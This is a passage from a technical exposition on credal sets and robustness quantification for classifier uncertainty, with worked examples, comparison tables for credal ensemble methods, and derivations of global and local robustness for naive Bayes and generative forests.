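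$$p^*(c) = L(c) + a\,[U(c) - L(c)], \qquad a = \frac{1-\sum_c L(c)}{\sum_c [U(c)-L(c)]}.$$

Here the lower bounds add up to 0.4 and the upper bounds to 2.0, so $a = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. The probabilities are 0.325 for rain, 0.2875 for sun and 0.3875 for cloud, and the prediction is cloud.

The uncertainty score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. In the example, the highest entropy is 1.58 bits, for the distribution that gives each class one third. The lowest is 1.16 bits, for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 0.43 bits. The ordinary ensemble score from the first section would be 0.35. If all the forecasters agreed, both scores would be zero.

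The wrapper gives a lot of weight to a single network whose prediction differs from the rest. With two classes, the intersection probability is the midpoint of the interval. If four networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.5, their average is 0.89 but the midpoint is 0.745. Lowering confidence in this way can improve calibration when the networks are overconfident but worsen it when they are not. Wang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On corrupted versions of the photographs, the wrapper reduced the calibration error from 0.314 to 0.200. On clean photographs, it increased the error from 0.015 to 0.033. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

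The entropy gap also takes longer to compute, at about 7 milliseconds per image for ten classes and 109 for a hundred, compared with 0.007 for the ordinary score. Merging the less likely classes cuts the time for a hundred classes to about 11 milliseconds. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compresses an ensemble into one network that predicts the intervals, which avoids running several networks for each prediction.

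### Networks that predict intervals directly

A year before the wrapper, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, had built the intervals into the networks themselves. Each network has two outputs per class, a midpoint $m_c$ and a half-length $h_c$. The lower bound on the probability of class $c$ is

$$L(c) = \frac{e^{m_c-h_c}}{e^{m_c-h_c}+\sum_{k\neq c} e^{m_k}},$$

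and the upper bound uses $m_c+h_c$ in place of $m_c-h_c$. One then averages the bounds of five such networks, predicts the class with the highest lower bound (or the highest upper bound, which gave almost the same accuracy), and uses the entropy gap as the score.

During training, the loss for the upper bound averages over all the examples in a batch, as usual, while the loss for the lower bound averages over only the half on which the network currently does worst. The test distribution may contain more examples like these, so the lower bound should reflect how the network does on them. If both losses used the whole batch, the two bounds would be equal.

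Using half the batch is an arbitrary choice that largely determines the size of the sets. With half the batch, the average score was 0.36 bits on familiar images and 1.61 on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. With 62.5% of the batch, the averages fell to 0.06 and 0.25. The house numbers still scored at least four times as high, so the score can rank images by how unusual they are. But a user cannot infer from its size how far the test distribution might be from the training data.

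### Telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones

Researchers usually test these methods by mixing images from the training dataset's own test set with images from another dataset. They then compute the ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a random image from the other dataset has a higher uncertainty score than a random image from the test set. Random scores would give 50%. The table shows results for ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks, averaged over 15 ensembles. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand classes. ImageNet-O consists of pictures from outside ImageNet's classes that classifiers tend to mistake for members of those classes.

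| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Credal wrapper | Credal deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 73.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 78.8% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 65.0–65.7% | 66.2% | 67.8% |

Both credal methods beat the ordinary ensemble in every row. The wrapper, which needs no new training, did better than the credal deep ensemble in two of the four CIFAR comparisons. On ImageNet-O, the hardest test, neither method improved much on the ordinary ensemble.

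A photograph of a house number belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, which are all animals or vehicles. The test therefore shows whether a score distinguishes images outside the classes from images within them. A score can do this well without separating correct from incorrect predictions on images that belong to one of the classes.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

The size of these sets depends on how much the networks disagree, so the sets have the same problem as bootstrap ensembles. Networks all trained on data from the first hospital in the earlier example can agree closely that a patient is ill and still be wrong about most such patients at the second hospital. The networks may also not be fully independent. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Kirsch showed in 2025 that implicit weight sharing can make an ensemble of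 large models behave like one with far fewer members.

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, try to make the networks differ more. They define the set by how well a model fits the training data compared with the best-fitting model. If $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to the observed classes, the set contains every model with

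$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(h)}{\max_{h'} \mathcal{L}(h')} \ge \alpha.$$

Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin give six heads. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and the ratio for the true value of 0.5 is $0.5^{10}/(0.6^6 \times 0.4^4) \approx 0.82$. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes the true value, while a threshold of 0.8 includes it.

Nobody can list all the neural networks that pass such a threshold, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set. They stop training each network at a different level of fit between $\alpha$ and 1. They also start each network with a strong bias towards one class and vary that class across the ensemble, so that the networks disagree completely at first and training reduces the disagreement.

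To check whether the sets contain the truth, they used datasets in which many people had labelled each item, and treated the shares of the labels as the true class probabilities. One of these had 100 labels for each pair of sentences. Credal deep ensembles did badly on this test because their intervals had shrunk almost to points, which rarely matched the labels. The relative-likelihood sets could cover the truth much more often, but only by being wider. (None of the methods so far guarantees a particular level of coverage, which is the aim of conformal methods.)

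Wider sets also made unfamiliar images harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2 reduced the ROC-AUC from 94.8% to 58.2%, because familiar images also had wide sets. An $\alpha$ that makes the sets trustworthy descriptions of the class probabilities can therefore make them nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar images.

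Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, criticise most earlier credal methods for neural networks, including credal deep ensembles, for measuring disagreement that comes mainly from random starting values. Their method, CreDRO, trains each network under a different assumption about how far the test distribution may differ from the training data. In an ensemble of five, the networks learn from the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch. The bounds for each class are again the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks predict.

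The next table compares the methods on ensembles of 20 smaller networks, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The credal Bayesian method in the second row uses a set of priors, as Walley's model does.

| Method | House numbers | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 94.8% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 90.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% |
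| Credal wrapper | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Credal deep ensemble | 94.3% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 95.1% | 88.4% |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 94.8% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| CreDRO | 97.4% | 92.7% | 92.5% | 96.4% | 91.1% |

The credal deep ensemble's seven-point lead on house numbers in 2024 did not reappear here, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble in two of the five columns. This comparison used different networks, and more of them. It also used a new implementation of the credal deep ensemble by Löhr and colleagues. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) mentions that they wrote it because the original code was available only for another software library. CreDRO leads every column by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

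Training on hard examples has a weakness, since an example may be hard because its label is wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, CreDRO's result on house numbers, with five networks, fell from 96.6% to 88.9%. This was still better than the wrapper, which scored 83.7% on the same data.

A test on Camelyon17, a large collection of tissue images, comes closer to what a hospital would need. The training images came from three medical centres and the test images from two others, which used different makes of scanner. Wang and colleagues removed the predictions with the highest uncertainty scores first and measured accuracy on the rest. If the scores are useful, accuracy rises as more predictions are removed. CreDRO did best. The credal deep ensembles had done well on house numbers, but here their accuracy fell as predictions were removed, so the predictions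 with the lowest uncertainty scores were wrong more often than average.

These experiments concern unfamiliar or shifted images, and they say little about small training sets. CIFAR-10 alone has 50,000 training images.

### Learning from several sources

Data from several hospitals show how distributions actually differ from place to place, while hard examples from one training set give only a guess at what a shift would look like. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to use multiple training sets, each with its own distribution, to build a credal set for the next source of data.

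One way to build a set of distributions from several data sources is to estimate a distribution for each source, apply epsilon-contamination to each, and take all mixtures of the results. Another is to find the highest probability that any source gives each outcome, then divide these values by the largest one to get upper bounds. In an example with four sources and three outcomes, the highest probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and dividing by 0.8 gives upper bounds of 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The lower bounds are all zero, so this set excludes very few distributions.

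The third construction sets lower bounds from the observed frequencies, and the resulting set of distributions can be too narrow. Suppose one source has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another has six 5s and two 6s. The rule takes the lowest frequency of each number but ignores zeros, so that it does not discard evidence from sources that do not overlap. The lower bound for 4 is therefore 1/3, and the set excludes the observed distribution of the second source, where 4 never occurs.

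The theory then bounds the error rate of a model that one learns from such data. The classical version of the result considers a finite number $|H|$ of candidate models, at least one of which makes no errors. One picks a model that makes no errors on $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new cases from the same distribution is at most

$$\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

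This follows because a model with an error rate above $e$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-e)^n \le \exp(-en)$, and there are at most $|H|$ such models. With 1,000 candidate models, 500 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2%.

In the credal version, the data may come from any distribution in the set. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024), an early sketch of the theory, gives a bound that depends on the credal set as well as on $|H|$ and $\delta$. It assumes that some candidate model makes no errors under at least one distribution in the set. Caprio and colleagues also derive bounds for cases with no perfect model and for infinitely many models, and they recover the classical results as special cases. A larger set protects against more kinds of shift, but the guarantee can only get weaker because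 it must cover every distribution in the set.

All of this requires the credal set to contain the distribution of the new data, which the training data cannot confirm. Caprio and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and say that their theorems need some prior knowledge of the true distribution.

### When the new source lies outside the span of the old ones

The most common form of this assumption is that the new distribution is a mixture of the old ones. If a model has error rates $R_1, \dots, R_d$ at $d$ hospitals, and a new hospital's distribution mixes theirs with weights $w_i$, the model's error rate at the new hospital is

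$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i.$$

If a classifier has error rates of 5%, 8% and 12% at three hospitals, its error rate on any mixture of their distributions is at most 12%. These rates do not bound its error rate at a hospital whose distribution is not such a mixture.

A new hospital can be outside the span even if it seems to lie between the old ones. Suppose one hospital treats only 30-year-olds and another only 70-year-olds. Every mixture of the two contains only 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds, so a hospital that treats 50-year-olds is not a mixture. Mixtures also limit the relation between features and class. If 90% of patients with certain features are ill at one hospital and 70% at another, the share in any mixture lies between 70% and 90%, so a hospital where the share is 40% is outside the span.

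If the assumption holds, the distribution of features at the new hospital is a mixture of the feature distributions at the old hospitals. Unlabelled data from the new hospital can sometimes show that it isn't, which refutes the assumption. A match doesn't prove the assumption, however, because the share of ill patients may still not fit.

Epsilon-contamination extends the set beyond the mixtures by letting a share $\varepsilon$ of cases follow any distribution. The model could be wrong on all of these cases, so the limit on its error rate becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\max_i R_i + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit of 12% rises to 20.8%. Larger shifts need a much larger $\varepsilon$. For the patients of whom 90% are ill at the first hospital and 40% at the second, a set around the first hospital's distribution includes the second's only if $(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.9 \le 0.4$, so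 $\varepsilon$ must be at least 5/9. At that size, a model that predicts "ill" is guaranteed an error rate of at most 60%. The model's error rate on these patients at the second hospital is exactly 60%, so the guarantee is correct, but it is too weak to be useful to a doctor.

### Choosing an attitude to risk after training

Even if the new source lies within the span, the credal set may not determine which model is best. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) shows that a credal set gives only a partial ranking, in which one model is at least as good as another if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the set. Suppose model A has error rates of 4%, 6% and 14% at three hospitals and model B has 9% at each. A has the lower average, at 8%, but B has the lower worst case, so neither is better under every distribution.

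Developers usually decide how cautious a model will be during training, by minimising either the average loss or the worst one. Singh and colleagues object that the developer may not know where the model will be used or what its users want. In their example, an engineer trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere. They argue that the doctor should choose how cautious the model is, and that more data from the same hospitals would not settle the question.

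Their framework therefore optimises over a range of attitudes to risk during training, and the user picks one at deployment. One way to define the range is *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst share $s$ of the sources. At $s = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $s$ gets smaller it approaches the worst case. For model A, the average over the worst 80% is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 14\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6\% + \left(0.8-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)\times 4\%}{0.8} = 9\%,$$

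the same as for model B. A doctor who cares about a smaller share than this should prefer B, and one who cares about a larger share should prefer A. CreDRO later used a similar range of assumptions, but spread it over the members of an ensemble and kept their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

When the credal set consists of mixtures of the sources, the most cautious setting protects only against the worst hospital in the training data, because no mixture has a higher error rate than that hospital. The doctor may know things about the new hospital that the engineer did not, such as the age of its patients or the make of its scanners. But if the new hospital's distribution is not a mixture of the old ones, the model can do worse there than at any of the old hospitals, whichever setting the doctor chooses.

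## Robustness of one prediction: how much the learned distribution can change

Most of the credal sets described so far have a size chosen in advance. Robustness quantification instead measures how large the set around the learned distribution can grow before the prediction for a particular patient changes.

### The definition

Detavernier and De Bock define the robustness value of a prediction in three steps.

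1. Choose a family of neighbourhoods of the learned distribution $p$, one for each radius. At radius 0 the neighbourhood contains only $p$, and each neighbourhood contains all the smaller ones.
2. Call the prediction $\hat{c}$ robust at a given radius if $\hat{c}$ is the single most probable class, given the observed features, under every distribution in the neighbourhood.
3. Take the smallest radius at which the prediction is no longer robust.

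A tie counts as a failure, so a prediction whose top two classes are already tied has a robustness value of zero. Other predictions never fail. This can happen when the neighbourhoods allow only covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but the class probabilities for given features do not. As long as the patient's features have nonzero probability, no distribution in these neighbourhoods predicts a different class. In a later paper, Detavernier and De Bock set the robustness value to infinity for predictions that never fail.

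To test whether a prediction is robust within a neighbourhood, it is enough to find, for each rival class $c$, the lowest value of $p'(\hat{c}, f) - p'(c, f)$ over all distributions $p'$ in the neighbourhood. The prediction is robust exactly when this value is positive for every rival. Enlarging the neighbourhood cannot raise this value, so a computer can find the robustness value by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten halvings narrow the interval from 0 to 1 to a width of less than 0.001.

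The robustness value depends on the kind of neighbourhood. The earlier distribution, which gives "ill" a probability of 0.7 and "healthy" 0.3, has a value of 2/7, or about 0.29, under epsilon-contamination. Under total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the value is 0.2, because moving 0.2 from "ill" to "healthy" produces a tie. Under the chi-squared divergence, which divides each squared change by the original probability and adds up the results, the value is about 0.19. Values from different kinds of neighbourhood therefore cannot be compared with each other.

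De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci (2014) studied this idea before it had its current name. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models*, they examined how far one can change all the parameters of a probabilistic model before its most probable outcome changes. Their example has two yes-or-no variables. The first is true with probability 0.45. The second is true with probability 0.2 if the first is true, and 0.9 if it is false. The most probable outcome is that only the second is true, with probability $0.55 \times 0.9 = 0.495$. The second most probable is that only the first is true, with probability $0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.36$.

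If each of the three parameters may move by up to $t$, the least favourable changes produce a tie when

$$(0.45+t)(0.8+t) = (0.55-t)(0.9-t),$$

which gives $t = 0.05$. Changing any one or two of the parameters by 0.06 is not enough to change the most probable outcome, so anyone who tested them singly or in pairs would miss how fragile it is. (De Bock and colleagues call such changes "global" because they affect every parameter. In the later papers, this is the local kind of robustness, and "global" means changing the joint distribution as a whole.)

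### How much uncertainty there can be

A robustness value measures how different the learned distribution and the test distribution can be before the prediction might change, whereas measures of epistemic uncertainty try to estimate how different they are. De Bock drew this contrast in a seminar talk in December 2025. A robustness value can be calculated without knowing the test distribution.

In the earlier example of two hospitals, the same features went with illness much less often at the second. A patient with those features has the same robustness value at both, just as the uncertainty scores were the same. The value is still correct at the second hospital because it measures how much the learned distribution can change before the prediction changes, not how much the two hospitals differ. But it cannot show whether the second hospital is similar enough to the first for the prediction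 to hold.

A high robustness value does not mean that a prediction is probably correct. If 55% of patients with the same features are ill, "ill" may remain the best prediction under many changes to the distribution and still be wrong for 45% of them. Detavernier and De Bock write that in the ideal case, where the learned distribution equals the test distribution, the class probabilities are the best possible assessment of a prediction and robustness has no use. They expect robustness to help when epistemic uncertainty is large and hard to estimate.

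A robustness value also describes the worst case. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) interpret the size of a neighbourhood in which a prediction is robust as a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty that the prediction can withstand. Distributions outside the neighbourhood may still give the same prediction. For example, a shift that makes "ill" even more common among similar patients doesn't change a prediction of "ill", however large the shift is.

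### Global robustness

For epsilon-contamination of the whole joint distribution, no search is necessary. Let $c_2$ be the second most probable class for the observed features $f$, and let

$$D = p(\hat{c}, f) - p(c_2, f)$$

be the difference between the joint probabilities of the top two classes. A distribution in the neighbourhood gives each class the joint probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p(c, f) + \varepsilon\, p^*(c, f),$$

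where $p^*$ may be any distribution. The worst choice of $p^*$ puts all its probability on the runner-up class together with exactly the observed features. Any probability it put on other features would have no effect on this comparison, and any it put on $\hat{c}$ with these features would support the prediction.

With this choice, the predicted class has a joint probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(\hat{c}, f)$ and the runner-up has $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(c_2, f) + \varepsilon$. They tie when $(1-\varepsilon)D = \varepsilon$, so global robustness is

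$$r_{\text{glob}}(f) = \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The other classes don't matter because they are less probable than the runner-up and would need a larger $\varepsilon$ to match the predicted class. Since $D$ is at most 1, global robustness is at most one half, which means that no prediction is safe if half of all cases may follow any rule.

The formula needs only two numbers from the classifier, whereas the ensemble scores in the first section require training ten more classifiers. It does require a generative classifier, since a discriminative one provides no joint probabilities. Splitting each joint probability into the probability of the features and the probability of the class given those features yields

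$$D = p(f)\,\big[\,p(\hat{c} \mid f) - p(c_2 \mid f)\,\big].$$

The term in brackets is the margin from the first section. Global robustness therefore ranks items with equally common features in the same order as the margin does. When two items have equal margins, the one with rarer features has lower global robustness.

### Two predictions with the same class probabilities

Suppose a naive Bayes classifier has two classes, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and uses two features. In case 1, the observed feature values have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 under A, and 0.3 and 0.4 under B. In case 2, the second feature value is the same but the first is rarer, with a probability of 0.08 under A and 0.03 under B.

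| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability of A and the features | $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.336$ | $0.6 \times 0.08 \times 0.7 = 0.0336$ |
| Joint probability of B and the features | $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.048$ | $0.4 \times 0.03 \times 0.4 = 0.0048$ |
| Probability of the features | 0.384 | 0.0384 |
| Probability of A given the features | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Difference $D$ | 0.288 | 0.0288 |
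| Global robustness | 0.224 | 0.028 |

The classifier predicts A with a probability of 0.875 in both cases, so the scores based on its class probabilities are the same. One minus the highest probability is 0.125, the margin is 0.75 and the entropy is 0.54 bits. But global robustness is eight times as high in case 1.

In the worst distribution for case 2, an extra 2.8% of all items belong to B and have exactly the same features as case 2. Items with these features then make up 6.5% of the total instead of 3.8%, and half of them belong to B. Overturning the prediction for case 1 in the same way takes 22.4% of all items, because so many items with case 1's features belong to A.

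A small training set is a reason to trust case 2 less. If there were 50 training examples, about 20 would belong to B. A feature probability of 0.3 in that class corresponds to six examples, but 0.03 corresponds to less than one, so the 0.03 estimate comes largely from smoothing. One more example of B with the rare value could change it a lot.

Global robustness doesn't account for the size of the training set. With 50,000 examples, the estimate of 0.03 would rest on about 600 examples of B, and the robustness value would still be 0.028, but the intervals of the imprecise Dirichlet model would be much narrower. A low global robustness value therefore means that the features are rare or the margin is small, whether or not data are scarce.

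The difference between the two cases also depends on the kind of shift. Suppose the features stay equally common and only the share of A among items with these features falls. The prediction then changes once the share falls from 0.875 to one half. The smallest contamination neighbourhood that contains such a distribution has $(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.875 = 0.5$, or $\varepsilon = 3/7$, in both cases. Case 2 is less robust only because contamination can also make its features more common. Those features are rare, so few additional items of class B with them are enough for class B to outnumber class A.

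### What happens when features are recorded more finely

Case 2 can arise from case 1 without any change in the evidence. Suppose the first feature value in case 1 is an age between 60 and 69, and a hospital starts recording age in single years. If the ten ages are equally common within each class, each has a probability of 0.08 under A and 0.03 under B. The global robustness value for a 63-year-old patient then falls from 0.224 to 0.028, although the probability of A is still 0.875. Walley similarly objected to smoothing because the probability of a red marble changed with how the other colours were grouped.

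If the hospital split every value of that feature into ten, $D$ would fall by the same factor for every patient and the ranking would stay the same. If it split only some values, patients with those values would move down the ranking. One defence of this is that finer recording lets the test distribution differ in more ways. The neighbourhood now contains distributions in which a small group of 63-year-olds belongs to B while everyone else is unaffected. But a real shift is unlikely to affect one year of age so much without affecting adjacent ages, and global robustness gives such a shift the same weight as any other.

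The robustness value drops to zero in the limit of exact measurement. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, note that this is typical of global contamination when features are continuous. An exact temperature of 38.2174 degrees has probability zero, so any positive amount of contamination placed on the combination of that temperature and the runner-up class is enough to change the prediction.

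A large number of features causes a similar problem. Twenty-two yes-or-no features have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and global robustness can never exceed the probability of the observed combination. These probabilities may differ by factors of thousands, whereas most margins differ far less, so the ranking can depend mainly on how rare each combination is. Suppose one combination has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while another has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The first has a $D$ of 0.0001 and the second about 0.00001, so the nearly even prediction counts as about ten times as robust as the nearly certain one. On a heart-scan dataset with 22 features, Detavernier and De Bock found that global robustness ranked the predictions of naive Bayes far worse than the uncertainty scores did. Local robustness,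 which changes each part of the model separately, did much better than global robustness but still not as well as the uncertainty scores.

### Compared with a credal classifier

A prediction is robust at a given radius exactly when a credal classifier that uses the same neighbourhood returns a single class. The robustness values are 0.224 in case 1 and 0.028 in case 2, so a credal classifier with a radius of 0.1 would return only A in case 1 and both classes in case 2. With a radius of 0.01 it would return only A in both cases, and with 0.3 it would return both classes in both cases.

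Detavernier and De Bock say their method was partly inspired by Corani and Zaffalon's finding that naive Bayes does worse on items for which its credal version returns several classes. The credal version divides items into two groups, those that get one class and those that get several. Robustness values instead place items on a scale, which is useful when, for example, a hospital has enough staff to check the least reliable 10% of predictions by hand.

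The method removes one arbitrary choice, the radius, but the user still has to choose the kind of neighbourhood, which can affect the ranking as well as the values. Under the neighbourhood that Lassance and De Bock propose for discriminative classifiers, cases 1 and 2 get the same value, because that value depends only on the class probabilities.

A robustness value also doesn't show which classes are plausible, as a credal classifier's output does. If a diagnosis has a robustness value of 0.01, a doctor can tell that at least one other disease is nearly as probable, but not whether there are one or five serious alternatives. To find out, the doctor needs a credal classifier's output or the class probabilities.

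### Other meanings of "robustness"

Robustness quantification keeps the features fixed and changes the classifier's probabilities. In machine learning, "robustness" more often refers to *adversarial robustness*, which concerns changes to the input. For example, a researcher might slightly alter the pixels of a photograph and check whether the classifier, with its probabilities unchanged, still recognises the object.

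The two-case example shows that a prediction's global robustness can differ greatly from its robustness to changes in the input. Suppose the first feature has a third possible value, with the remaining probability of 0.12 under A and 0.67 under B. Switching either case to this value makes B the more probable class, with a probability of 68%. Both predictions are therefore equally easy to overturn by changing the input, although their global robustness differs by a factor of eight. Conversely, if a classifier ignores the features and always gives A a probability of 51%, no change to the input can alter its prediction, but its global robustness is below 0.02 for every item.

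Robustness also commonly refers to how well a classifier as a whole holds up under distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by comparing TabPFN's accuracy on heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary. This measurement requires labelled data from the new hospital and averages over all patients, so it does not show which of two Hungarian patients has the more reliable prediction. A robustness value applies to a single prediction and requires no data from Hungary, but it cannot show how much accuracy the classifier has lost there.

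*Distributionally robust training* also uses a neighbourhood of distributions, but for choosing a model. One fixes the neighbourhood $\mathcal{P}$ in advance and looks for the model $h$ with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_h\; \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss of } h].$$

The result is a different classifier, which may make different predictions. CreDRO, from the previous section, trains its networks on the hardest part of each batch for this reason. Robustness quantification takes an already trained classifier, leaves its predictions unchanged and assigns a number to each one.

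An epsilon-contamination neighbourhood can distinguish between individual predictions even though it does not help to choose between models. As in the previous section, a model with an error rate of $R$ under the learned distribution has a worst-case error rate of $(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon$ under epsilon-contamination. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1, this increases with $R$, so minimising the worst-case error rate selects the same model as minimising the ordinary error rate. For individual predictions, the worst case differs from item to item, and the same neighbourhood separates case 1 from case 2.

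## Changing the parts of a model: naive Bayes, forests and other graphical models

Global robustness allows all the contamination to go to one class and one exact combination of features. Many real changes are broader. For example, if a hospital switches to a more sensitive thermometer, more of its patients will count as having a fever, whatever their other symptoms. *Local robustness* covers such changes by perturbing each part of the model separately while keeping the model's structure.

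In naive Bayes, the parts are the distribution over classes and, for each class, a distribution over the values of each feature. A model with three classes and four features therefore has 13 parts. Local robustness puts a neighbourhood around each part and combines the distributions in these neighbourhoods in every possible way, so every distribution in the resulting set is another naive Bayes model. Detavernier and De Bock took this construction from Zaffalon's naive credal classifier, which also gives each part its own set of probabilities.

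### Naive Bayes

Suppose one contaminates every part with the same $\varepsilon$. The worst distribution for a prediction $\hat{c}$ makes every factor in the joint probability of $\hat{c}$ as low as possible and every factor for a rival class $c$ as high as possible. A contaminated probability $p$ can fall to $(1-\varepsilon)p$ or rise to $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon$. All these extremes can occur together, because each class has its own feature probabilities, and moving class probability to $c$ lowers $\hat{c}$ at the same time. With $N$ features, the two classes tie when

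$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N+1}\,p(\hat{c}, f) = \big[(1-\varepsilon)p(c)+\varepsilon\big]\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-\varepsilon)p(f_i \mid c)+\varepsilon\big].$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-\varepsilon)^{N+1}$ gives

$$p(\hat{c}, f) = \big(p(c)+t\big)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(p(f_i \mid c)+t\big), \qquad t = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

So one adds the same amount $t$ to each factor of the rival class until the product equals the joint probability of the predicted class. The product always increases with $t$, so there is exactly one solution for each rival. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, $t$ is 1 and the product is at least 1, so the solution for $\varepsilon$ is never above $1/2$. Local robustness is the smallest such $\varepsilon$ over all rivals.

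For case 1 of the earlier example, the equation is $(0.4+t)(0.3+t)(0.4+t) = 0.336$. Halving the interval from 0 to 0.5 gives $\varepsilon = 0.25$, where the product is 0.341, slightly too high. At $\varepsilon = 0.125$ the product is 0.131, which is too low. Further halving gives $t \approx 0.330$ and a local robustness of about 0.248. For case 2, where one feature value is ten times rarer, the equation is $(0.4+t)(0.03+t)(0.4+t) = 0.0336$, and the local robustness is about 0.093.

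Case 1 is therefore 2.7 times as robust as case 2 locally and eight times as robust globally. In the worst local distribution for case 2, class B's share rises from 40% to 46%, and the rare feature value's share within B rises from 3% to 12%. These changes affect every item in class B, whatever its second feature. Global contamination can add only class B items that match case 2 exactly, so a much smaller amount is enough to change the prediction.

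Case 1's local value of 0.248 is larger than its global value of 0.224, but the two are on different scales. If each of three factors keeps 75.2% of its original weight, only about 42% of the joint distribution is guaranteed to remain unchanged.

With local contamination, a class other than the runner-up can be the first to tie with the predicted class, which cannot happen with global contamination, so one has to solve the equation for every rival. Suppose classes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the two observed feature values have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 under A, 0.5 and 0.5 under B, and 0.9 and 0.27 under C. The joint probabilities are 0.144, 0.075 and 0.073, so A is the predicted class and B is the runner-up. But C ties with A at $\varepsilon \approx 0.087$, before B does at 0.091, because adding $t$ has a larger relative effect on a small factor like 0.27.

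### What the separate changes leave out

Keeping the model's structure also preserves its errors, such as the double counting of fever and chills described in the first section. If 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a fever, the local robustness of "ill" for a patient with a fever is 0.179. Adding chills as a second feature raises it to 0.219. No radius can correct this, because the features are independent within each class in every distribution in the neighbourhood.

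A feature that is independent of the class has the opposite effect. Adding a third feature to case 1, with an observed value that has probability 0.5 under both classes, leaves the probability of A at 0.875 but lowers local robustness from 0.248 to 0.196. Local robustness falls because the neighbourhood includes distributions in which this feature differs between the classes and counts against A. Global robustness falls more, from 0.224 to 0.126.

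Using one radius for every part also ignores how much data each part was estimated from. In the earlier example with 8 ill and 12 healthy patients, the naive credal classifier with $s = 2$ contaminates the class probabilities by 2/22, the feature probabilities of ill patients by 2/10 and those of healthy patients by 2/14. Local robustness would contaminate all of them equally, even if one class had five training examples and the other 5,000. Detavernier and De Bock mention that each part could have its own amount of contamination, with the sum as the radius, but they do not develop this.

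### Generative forests

Naive Bayes is easy to perturb because its joint probability is a single product. A random forest is harder to perturb because it consists of many decision trees and normally provides only class probabilities. In *Joints in Random Forests*, Correia, Peharz and de Campos introduced *generative forests*, which turn the trees into a joint distribution.

Each branch of a tree gets a weight equal to the share of training examples reaching the split that follow that branch. In an example from *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests*, by Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020), 20 of 100 training examples go to one leaf and the other 80 split evenly between two more. The branches at the first split have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and those at the second have 0.5 each. Each leaf gets a distribution that treats the class and the features as independent of one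 another within that leaf. The tree's joint probability for a class and a set of feature values is the sum of the leaves' probabilities, each multiplied by the weights of the branches that lead to that leaf. The forest averages the joint distributions of its trees.

The features can still depend on one another across the whole tree, because different leaves have different distributions. This makes a generative forest more flexible than naive Bayes.

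To find the robustness value, Detavernier and De Bock perturb the branch weights. They leave the leaf distributions unchanged and give every tree the same importance. For a predicted class $\hat{c}$, a rival $c$ and a given radius, the calculation runs from the leaves to the root:

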